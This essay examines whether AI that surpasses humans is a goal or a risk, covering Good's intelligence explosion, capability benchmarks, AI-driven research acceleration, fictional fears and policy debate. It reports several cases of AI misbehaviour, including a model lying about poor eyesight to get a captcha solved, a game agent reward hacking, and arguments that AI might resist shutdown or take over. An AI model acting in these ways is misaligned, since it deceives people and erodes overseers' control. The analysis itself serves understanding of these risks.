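# Whether AI That Surpasses Human Capabilities Should Be a Goal or Is a Risk

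## What it means for AI to surpass people, and how far it has

The debate over machines that surpass people in intellect took its modern form with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), an essay by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

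That sentence contains both the goal and the risk. People gain a machine that can invent whatever else they need if the condition holds, but otherwise they have built something more capable than themselves that they cannot direct. Good favoured building it. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a web page of quotations, includes the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and quotes the line about the last invention without the condition.

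Several AI companies now say they intend to build systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work. Some people see this as the purpose of the field and attribute fear of it to old stories about creatures that turn on their makers. Others think it is the main danger AI poses, and still others think it is the wrong goal.

Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at all such activities would also beat them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call this process, in which AI does the research that produces the next, more capable AI, recursive self-improvement.

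Good's word "unquestionably" was too strong. Suppose that each generation of AI designs the next, that every improvement is equally large, and that the first takes a year. If each later improvement takes half as long as the one before it, the endless series fits into two years, which is an explosion in Good's sense. If each instead takes a quarter longer than the last, because the easy ideas are found first, progress slows down even though machines do all the work. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how AI research actually proceeds.

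### Four senses of "surpass"

People use the word "surpass" for at least four different outcomes, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

AI can *outperform* people, which means only that it does a given task better than they do. Chess programs, for example, have long played better than any human champion.

AI can *outrun oversight* by improving faster than people can understand, test and correct it. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of this on November 22, 2026. He said that AI might greatly speed up the development of its own next generation as early as 2027, that the techniques for understanding and monitoring models might not keep pace, and that the companies should agree on a joint limit.

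AI *takes over* when it gains the decision-making power that people held before, whether it seizes that power or people hand it over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company's people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. If OpenAI handed those decisions to its AI agents because the agents decided faster, AI would have taken over the laboratory without rebelling.

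Finally, AI can *replace* people, either by existing in their place or by leaving them without a role that matters. The second would happen in an economy that no longer needed anything a person could make, know or decide, even if everyone lived comfortably.

A person can consistently want AI that outperforms people and dread AI that replaces them. A cancer patient may want software that reads scans better than any radiologist, and may also want doctors to keep running the hospital. OpenAI's published position similarly combines two aims. Its charter aims at systems that outperform people, while *Built for broad benefit* requires powerful systems to stay aligned with human intent and under human control. So a researcher who calls surpassing people the whole point and a critic who calls it a catastrophe may not be contradicting each other, since they may have different outcomes in mind.

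The optimist and the critic do disagree if the critic thinks that one outcome leads to the next. On that view, a system that outperforms people at AI research will speed up its own development, people will be unable to check work they cannot follow, and institutions that cannot check the system's work will end up deferring to it. An optimist has to reject at least one of these steps, for instance by arguing that people can check work they could not have done themselves, or that they can keep the power to decide even when the machine's advice is better than their own judgement.

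*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and conduct accord with what people intend or value. *Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Good's word "docile" covers both alignment and human control, but a system can have one without the other. People can keep control of a badly aligned system while it is too weak to resist them, and they could in principle lose control of one that still treats them well.

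### What the companies say they are building

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. OpenAI, whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, sets a higher bar in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An AI must therefore surpass people to qualify. The definition counts work that somebody pays for and requires the system to act with little supervision, but an AI could meet it even if people still did many things better. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which would be much harder to check because it names no task or threshold.

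*Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. It is the closest current term to Good's ultraintelligent machine, and two companies have made it their stated aim. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone in a July 2025 letter, describing it as a tool each person would use to pursue their own goals. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, says a safe superintelligence is its only goal and product.

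The other two leading laboratories set no such threshold in their mission statements. Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and Anthropic says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Both companies still compete to build the most capable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the models as built for the most daunting technical challenges, and reports that they took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

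All five companies want AI that outperforms people at something, but none states taking over or replacing people as an aim. They qualify their goals with the words "safe", "responsibly" and "benefit", which serve the same purpose as Good's condition.

OpenAI's statements have also shifted. According to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026 put less stress on a future AGI and more on present questions of power. The company's technical target is more specific. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In September 2026 it said that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is thus building what Good's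 argument requires, but it wrote in the same post that its reasons for automating research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

### How well AI performed by December 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long skilled people took to do it. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that those of public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

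The trend is more certain than the figure of 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which is often based on a few attempts or, where no person succeeded, on an estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to about 62.

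Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Above about 30 minutes, difficulty rose close to linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the more recent doublings probably represent more progress than some of the early ones.

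A second measure is how well AI does paid work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

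Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. The best score was 8% in early 2025, when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in a paper of the same name, and has since risen to 74.2%, achieved by Fable 5.2 with tools.

These are large gains in a short time, and AI that outperforms people is no longer hypothetical. But all three tests consist of tasks that someone has already defined. An exam question has a known answer, and a freelance project comes with a brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do all the work of a digital profession. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the actual work of Epoch AI, a research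 group that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

Judgement is a particular weak point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two results from the open-ended tasks in METR's update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up in just those two areas and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

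Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The rate varies widely with the type of work. Agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Because 46% is close to half, the time horizon on this research is probably somewhere near two to four hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks, though the models and the tasks both differ.

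Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a more drastic conclusion from the same kind of data. Naam compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and finds that extrapolating METR's chart gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the figure at Google, which would put the real horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Much of this gap may come from the 80% threshold. If a fifth of the tasks that staff hand to agents are impossible or badly specified, no agent can reach 80% at any length. Naam's addendum discusses impossible tasks, but the comparison at 50% is safer and still shows a large gap, of tenfold.

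None of these numbers bears directly on oversight, takeover or replacement. A time horizon measures what a model can do when asked, not what goals it pursues or whether anyone could stop it.

### Whether AI has begun to improve itself

AI research is the one kind of work where AI that outperforms people could quickly advance beyond their ability to oversee it. In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main findings were that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

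Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. A doubling is also well short of Good's scenario. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, could fully automate AI research.

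Full automation of AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion either. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks Good's loop into three stages and assesses how strong each one is when the supply of computer chips stays fixed. In the first, more capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson judges this stage much stronger than before in light of METR's findings. In the second, more labour adds to the total research effort, though perhaps by less and less, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. Davidson's view of this stage changed only slightly. Research had doubled in speed without running short of chips, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow research later. In the third, more effort yields more capable AI, unless the remaining improvements become too hard to find. Davidson judges this stage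 somewhat stronger than before. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, and considers an explosion afterwards moderately more likely than before, though still "far from inevitable".

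## The view that the fear comes from cautionary stories

Long before anyone built a computer, writers described artificial servants that escape their makers' control. Some people who welcome AI that surpasses human abilities think the fear of it comes more from these stories than from anything engineers know about machines.

### What happens in the stories

In the Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humanity. Zeus chains him to a rock, where an eagle eats his liver each day, and sends Pandora to humanity with her jar of evils. The poet Hesiod draws the moral that nobody can outwit Zeus. The fire harms no one, so the myth is a poor match for a machine that attacks its maker.

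In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life with sacred words. In one popular version, Rabbi Loew of Prague makes a golem as a servant and shuts it down before every Sabbath by taking the holy name out of its mouth. One Friday he forgets, and the golem rampages until he removes the name.

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), a boy has a similar lapse. He enchants a broom to carry water for him but cannot remember the word that stops it, so the broom keeps following his order after he wants it to stop. When he splits it with an axe, both halves carry water, and the flood ends only when the sorcerer comes home.

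In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature, finds it hideous and runs away. The creature teaches itself to speak and looks for company, but everyone who sees it drives it off. It kills Victor's young brother and then asks Victor to make it a companion. Victor starts to make one but destroys it before it is finished. The creature then murders his best friend and his bride.

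The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), about a company that sells artificial workers. The robots do all the work, people stop having children, and the robots revolt and kill everyone except one man who still works with his hands. Čapek was criticizing an industry that makes people unnecessary in order to sell cheap labour. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), the American military gives control of its weapons to a computer network called Skynet, which decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war.

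Only the last three stories contain a creation that deliberately attacks people, and even these differ. Čapek's robots replace people as workers well before they take over, while Skynet takes over because generals gave it the power to.

Readers also disagree about what Shelley was warning against. Greenbaum and Gerstein (2025), in *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein's fateful mistake?*, argue that popular culture has misread the novel, and that its lesson is that people should not abandon the dangerous things they create. McKinney (2025) draws the same lesson from Guillermo del Toro's film version. There is good support for this in the novel, where the creature tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." On this reading, an AI developer may build something powerful but must stay responsible for it afterwards.

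Readers can find an argument against building in Shelley's novel, as well as one for responsible creation. Victor destroys the companion because he fears that the pair would have children and "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth", endangering humanity's existence. Kinder treatment of the first creature might have prevented the murders, but it would not have settled whether to create a stronger species that could multiply.

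### Asimov's Frankenstein complex

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the fear its name. In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he complained that the magazines of his youth had only one plot, in which "robots were created and destroyed their creator". He resolved to write about robots as engineers would build them, with safeguards like the hilt on a knife or the banister on a staircase. His safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

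Asimov used the phrase "Frankenstein complex" for the assumption that artificial beings will turn on their makers, but he treated the fear as partly justified in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a story that uses the phrase. In the story, a company has weakened the First Law in a few robots so that they will stop interfering with dangerous work, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin wants to destroy them. A colleague replies that "this Frankenstein Complex you're exhibiting has a certain justification", and that this is why the First Law exists. Calvin is proved right when one of the altered robots tries to attack her.

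Asimov rejected the assumption that robots must rebel, but his robots are safe only because someone engineered them to be. They become dangerous when someone removes part of that engineering for convenience.

### The modern case

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave one of the best-known modern versions of the argument in his 2015 essay *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and observes that the goal has to come from somewhere else. On this view, an intelligent system need not want anything, including power. Pinker wrote that stories of machines overthrowing their masters "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

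The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun added an evolutionary explanation in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Humans are a social species in which high rank brought food and mates, so natural selection favoured a drive to dominate. Computers did not evolve this way, but people "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance" because they see both in themselves. Zador and LeCun accepted that people could use AI as a weapon and that it could disrupt the economy, but they rejected the idea that it would seize power for itself.

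In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, traced a fear "deeply coded into our culture" to stories from Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. He argued that expecting AI to decide to kill people is a category error, because AI is code that people build, own and control, and is no more likely than a toaster to come alive.

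Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social impact of AI at Stanford, made a similar case in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He was replying to Andrea Miotti, who had called in the same magazine for an international treaty banning superintelligence. Kaplan argues that people find the takeover scenario familiar because it is "a persistent trope of science fiction", and that computers have no goals apart from what people instruct them to do, so a superintelligent machine would wait for input. He also suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" to see how much more plausible the claim becomes.

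Other writers examine the stories people tell about real AI systems. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter discusses an anecdote that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. In Harari's version, OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. It found a site where people hire workers for odd jobs, asked a worker to solve the puzzle, and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker asked whether it was a robot. Gefter calls this version "wildly misleading" because the experimenters had suggested the hiring site and carried out the model's actions on the web for it. Their help makes the episode look much less like an escape, but the model did produce the lie about its eyesight, so some reason for worry remains.

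In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball blames the AI industry for the fear. He argues that companies have drawn on a long history of tales about intelligent machines, and on their own myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so that the danger of AI becomes proof of its makers' genius. Ball thinks that people in the industry now believe the myth themselves, and he complains that journalists rarely ask where their beliefs came from. Although Ball distrusts AI companies, he traces the fear to inherited stories, as does Andreessen, who invests in them.

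### The argument and its weak points

These writers are offering, in whole or in part, a *debunking argument*, which holds that a belief is unreliable because of where it came from. Written out in full, it needs three premises:

1. People expect AI to take over mainly because they know stories in which creations turn on their makers.
2. Those stories would exist, and would grip people just as much, whether or not AI was dangerous.
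3. People have no other good reason to expect AI to take over.
4. Therefore, their expectation is unjustified.

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that the belief is unjustified, not that it is false. Suppose a child thinks a red mushroom is poisonous because a witch in a fairy tale used one. The child's reason is bad, but the mushroom may still be poisonous.

Premise 1 is a claim about psychology. Stories may well explain why an audience gasps so quickly at Harari's anecdote. They explain much less about why experts disagree, since Kaplan himself says that everyone knows the scenario, and Pinker and Andreessen grew up with the same films as the researchers who are afraid.

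Ball's version can explain the difference by pointing to the culture of AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, set off the debate Ball describes when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. Giving up a job suggests that a person is sincere, but a sincere person may have absorbed a mistaken belief from colleagues or may have learned something at work that outsiders do not know. Telling which happened requires examining the person's reasons.

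Andreessen's essay includes an objection to premise 2, the claim that the stories have no connection with real danger. He supposes that such myths evolved to make people take the risks of new technology seriously, since fire, for example, can burn down a city. If so, the stories preserve some experience of what happens when people use powers they cannot fully control. That experience is still a poor guide to computers, because storytellers choose events that hold an audience, and the tale of the broom would not have lasted two centuries if the broom had stopped when the bath was full.

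The argument is weakest at premise 3, because some warnings about AI rest on reasoning that doesn't depend on stories. For example, a company might give a system a target that leaves out something people care about, and the system might pursue it faster than anyone can check the results. Each step may be unlikely in a given case, but none requires the machine to have an alpha male's desire for power.

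Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals supports this warning as much as it answers the films, because if intelligence does not supply a goal, it does not supply a good one either. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker replied that a machine clever enough to run an economy would hardly be stupid enough to misunderstand its instructions, and that engineers test what they build. The point about testing is serious, but it depends on whether people can test systems that outperform them. The point about understanding is weaker, because a machine could understand its instructions and still not do what was intended, just as a tax lawyer can know what a legislature intended and still advise a client to exploit the wording.

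Zador and LeCun likewise address only the fear that a machine will want to dominate for its own sake. People have driven many species out of their habitats by farming and building roads, without wanting to dominate them. Some researchers also argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, a claim known as *instrumental convergence*. This claim may or may not be true, but the fact that machines lack evolved ambition does not refute it.

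Optimists face a further difficulty, because hopes for AI come from stories too. In Homer's *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has golden maidservants who can think and speak, and tripods that roll to the gods' feasts by themselves. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They found four hopes and paired each with a fear:

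| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity in the process |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: having no use |
| Gratification: machines that meet every desire | Alienation: people no longer needing one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turning on their owners |

Cave and Dihal argue that each hope can turn into its paired fear when people lose control of the machine. Good's proviso that the machine be "docile" also makes the hope depend on control. Anyone who dismisses the fears because they resemble fiction must dismiss the hopes for the same reason. Kaplan ends his essay by asking readers to choose a future more like *Star Trek* than *The Terminator*, and Andreessen titled his "Why AI Will Save the World."

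Kaplan's substitution test has the same problem. "AI will save humanity" may sound more plausible than "AI will destroy humanity", but a sentence can sound plausible because it is familiar or pleasant. The two claims are also compatible, since a technology could cure most diseases and later cause a catastrophe.

### How stories can distort judgement anyway

Defenders of the debunking view can give up the claim that the fear is baseless and keep the more modest claim that stories make people misjudge which outcomes are likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman provided good evidence for this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade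 Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability. That cannot be right, because a break that follows an invasion also counts as a break. Adding the invasion turned the event into a story, which made it easier to believe.

Suppose the plot of a film about a robot uprising needs five things to happen in turn, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole plot then has about a 33% chance of happening, but viewers who watch it unfold smoothly over two hours may feel that it is far more likely.

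Stories can also make people underestimate danger. Suppose there are three independent ways people could lose control of AI, each with a 10% chance, and only one resembles a film. The chance of at least one happening is about 27%, but someone who considers only that one will estimate 10%. A slow transfer of decisions to software makes a dull plot, so people watching for hostile robots may overlook it.

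Some of the people most worried about AI have themselves criticized reasoning about it from fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, warned in a 2007 essay against "generalization from fictional evidence". His example was a discussion of AI that starts from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He argued that even someone who rejects the film has let it determine which possibilities to discuss.

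Fictional portrayals of AI still come up in Congress. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, describes a hearing at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi illustrated a rogue AI army with a clip that he wrongly said was from *The Matrix*. Mowshowitz takes the risk of rogue AI seriously but found the moment embarrassing. He also thought such muddled thinking could lead people to notice true and important things.

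Companies also train AI systems on text that includes these stories, so the stories may influence how the systems behave as well as how people judge them.

### Wiener against Samuel

A dispute from 1960 shows that much of a warning can remain after its stories are removed. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore remain under their control.

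Wiener based his conclusion that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" on a program that learned to play checkers. A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and chooses the move with the best total. The learning program also reviewed its past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

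Wiener thought that people could probably understand any machine eventually, but he saw a danger that they would understand it too late. He compared this with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the nerves no longer signal where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine might have a working off switch but lack the information to know when to use it.

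Wiener cited the Sorcerer's Apprentice and imagined the boy searching his master's library for the right spell while the water rose. In his industrial version, a bottle factory instructed to maximize production bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouses with bottles nobody will buy. He also described W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father uses a wish-granting talisman to ask for £200. His son then dies in the machinery at the factory where the son works, and the company sends the family £200 in consolation.

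Wiener valued these tales because the magic in them grants exactly what people ask for, even when they have asked for the wrong thing. He wrote that if people use a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere, they need to be certain beforehand that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". He applied this to war, where a computer that had learned strategy from war games might win on points but sacrifice the nation if the scoring rules left out the nation's survival.

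Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM and had written the checkers program, published his refutation in the same journal, *Science*, that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of his reply, which begins, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". Samuel continued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that has not gone in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

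Samuel was right that his program had no will, which matters because another of Wiener's arguments does seem to depend on machines having one. Wiener wrote that people want a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He recalled clever Greek slaves who must have dominated their Roman masters, and thought machines were coming closer to ruling people as they improved. Pinker and LeCun could fairly object that human slaves had wishes of their own, and that Wiener did not show machines would have them too.

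Samuel's reply does not answer the bottle factory example. The owner put in the goal and the rules, and everything the factory did followed from them, without magic or malfunction. He still went bankrupt because he had not foreseen what his instructions implied. In writing of "subsidiary intentions", Samuel concedes the point Wiener needed, that a machine can derive aims its programmer never considered.

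A problem like the one in the bottle factory example occurred on a smaller scale in 2016, when OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The researchers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It repeatedly crashed and caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

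Samuel also wrote that a machine could do nothing until someone had "instructed" it how to proceed. That describes the programs of 1960 better than current ones. Developers of large AI models choose the data, the training method and the reward, and training sets billions of numerical weights that nobody writes by hand. Those weights still come entirely from what people put in, but people cannot interpret most of them.

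Later events gave both Samuel and Wiener some support. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Wiener was wrong about some things. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he predicted factories with almost no employees and an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty" in a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*; employment instead grew for decades.

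In 1981 Samuel also noted that Wiener had once underestimated computers. In 1952 Wiener had expected the machine to remain far less complex than the brain, so the danger did not worry him much. He grew more worried as machines improved. His 1960 warning applied only to machines that act faster than people can follow and whose aims people have stated badly. Few machines in Samuel's lifetime met both conditions in work that mattered, so two decades without disaster were weak evidence against the warning. Freethink's article, first published by a project that collects past panics about technology, treats the failed prophecy as a reason to doubt today's warnings. The failure is a reason to doubt predictions of when disaster will come, but the reasoning about badly stated goals has held up well.

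### Frankenstein on both sides in September 2026

American politicians drew opposite conclusions from the same events in September 2026. Coxon left Anthropic on September 8, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Rozen reported for Reuters that the response in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, with Democrats leading the calls for new rules and a smaller number of Republicans joining them.

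*'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026) covered the lawmakers who wanted guardrails before the November elections, and its title comes from their side of the debate. The comparison treats the companies as expert witnesses, so if the monster's maker says it is getting loose, the authorities should listen and act. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona used a similar image when he called for stronger federal oversight (Blog for Arizona, *Gallego Warns AI Could Become 'Monster on the Loose'*, 2026).

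Vice President JD Vance used Frankenstein to reject the companies' request for regulation. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told them on the All-In Podcast (Times of Oman, *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026). If it was too late to stop, he said, they should build defences and share them. Vance complained that Anthropic's newest models could help hackers while businesses could not get the tools they wanted to defend themselves. He accepted that Amodei was sincere. Yet Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reports that he also called the companies' push for regulation a "Trojan horse", an allusion to the ancient story of a dangerous gift.

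Both sides assumed that the companies might be making a monster, but they disagreed about who should deal with it. Vance's answer resembles the reading of Shelley in which the maker must take responsibility. The lawmakers could reply that no one should rely on Victor Frankenstein. Late in the novel, Victor does go to the authorities. He tells a magistrate in Geneva everything, and the magistrate answers that he probably can't catch the creature.

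A bipartisan House bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them, suspend them or shut them down. This would be like giving the sorcerer's apprentice the word that stops the broom. Developers would still have to notice in time that they needed to intervene, and Wiener worried about this because machines can work faster than people can follow.

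## The view that surpassing people is the purpose of AI

People who hold this view argue that the purpose of machines is to do things better than people can. A crane lifts more than a builder, and a calculator makes fewer mistakes than its owner. They see AI as extending this to thinking. They argue that AI that only matched people would waste most of the opportunity, because the problems people most want solved are the ones that human effort has failed to solve. A few go further and want AI to be humanity's heir, but most want it to work for people.

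Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Google DeepMind, long described the company's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. His best evidence is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry. In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to end all disease within about a decade.

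Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, made a broader claim in *The Gentle Singularity*. He named intelligence and energy as the two main limits on human progress and expected both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With those and good governance, he wrote, people could in theory have anything else. He described OpenAI as, above all, "a superintelligence research company". Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 he was looking ahead to what comes after superintelligent AI.

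Altman mentions good governance only in brackets, but much of the benefit of greater intelligence depends on it. More than a million people a year die of tuberculosis, which antibiotics have been able to cure for decades. More intelligence might produce better drugs, but those patients lacked the drugs that already exist.

### Amodei's forecast

The most detailed account of the benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

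Amodei does not expect these geniuses to solve everything immediately. He asks how much each kind of work would speed up with more intelligence, and what else holds it back. Cells take time to grow, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and the law limits what anyone may do to a patient.

Amodei still expects a great deal from AI in biology, because he thinks about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known of that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Amodei infers that cleverer researchers would make such discoveries sooner, and guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as fast. That would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He thinks this could bring reliable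 prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, 95% fewer cancer cases and deaths, and a lifespan of about 150 years.

The CRISPR story shows that one discovery came later than it could have. It is weaker evidence that hundreds more remain to be made, as Amodei believes, or that those would be as easy to turn into treatments. He calls his predictions guesses, and nobody can check them yet, because the 5 to 10 years he allows for them start only when AI fits his description. In late 2026, models were closer to that description in mathematics and programming than in work that depends on judgement.

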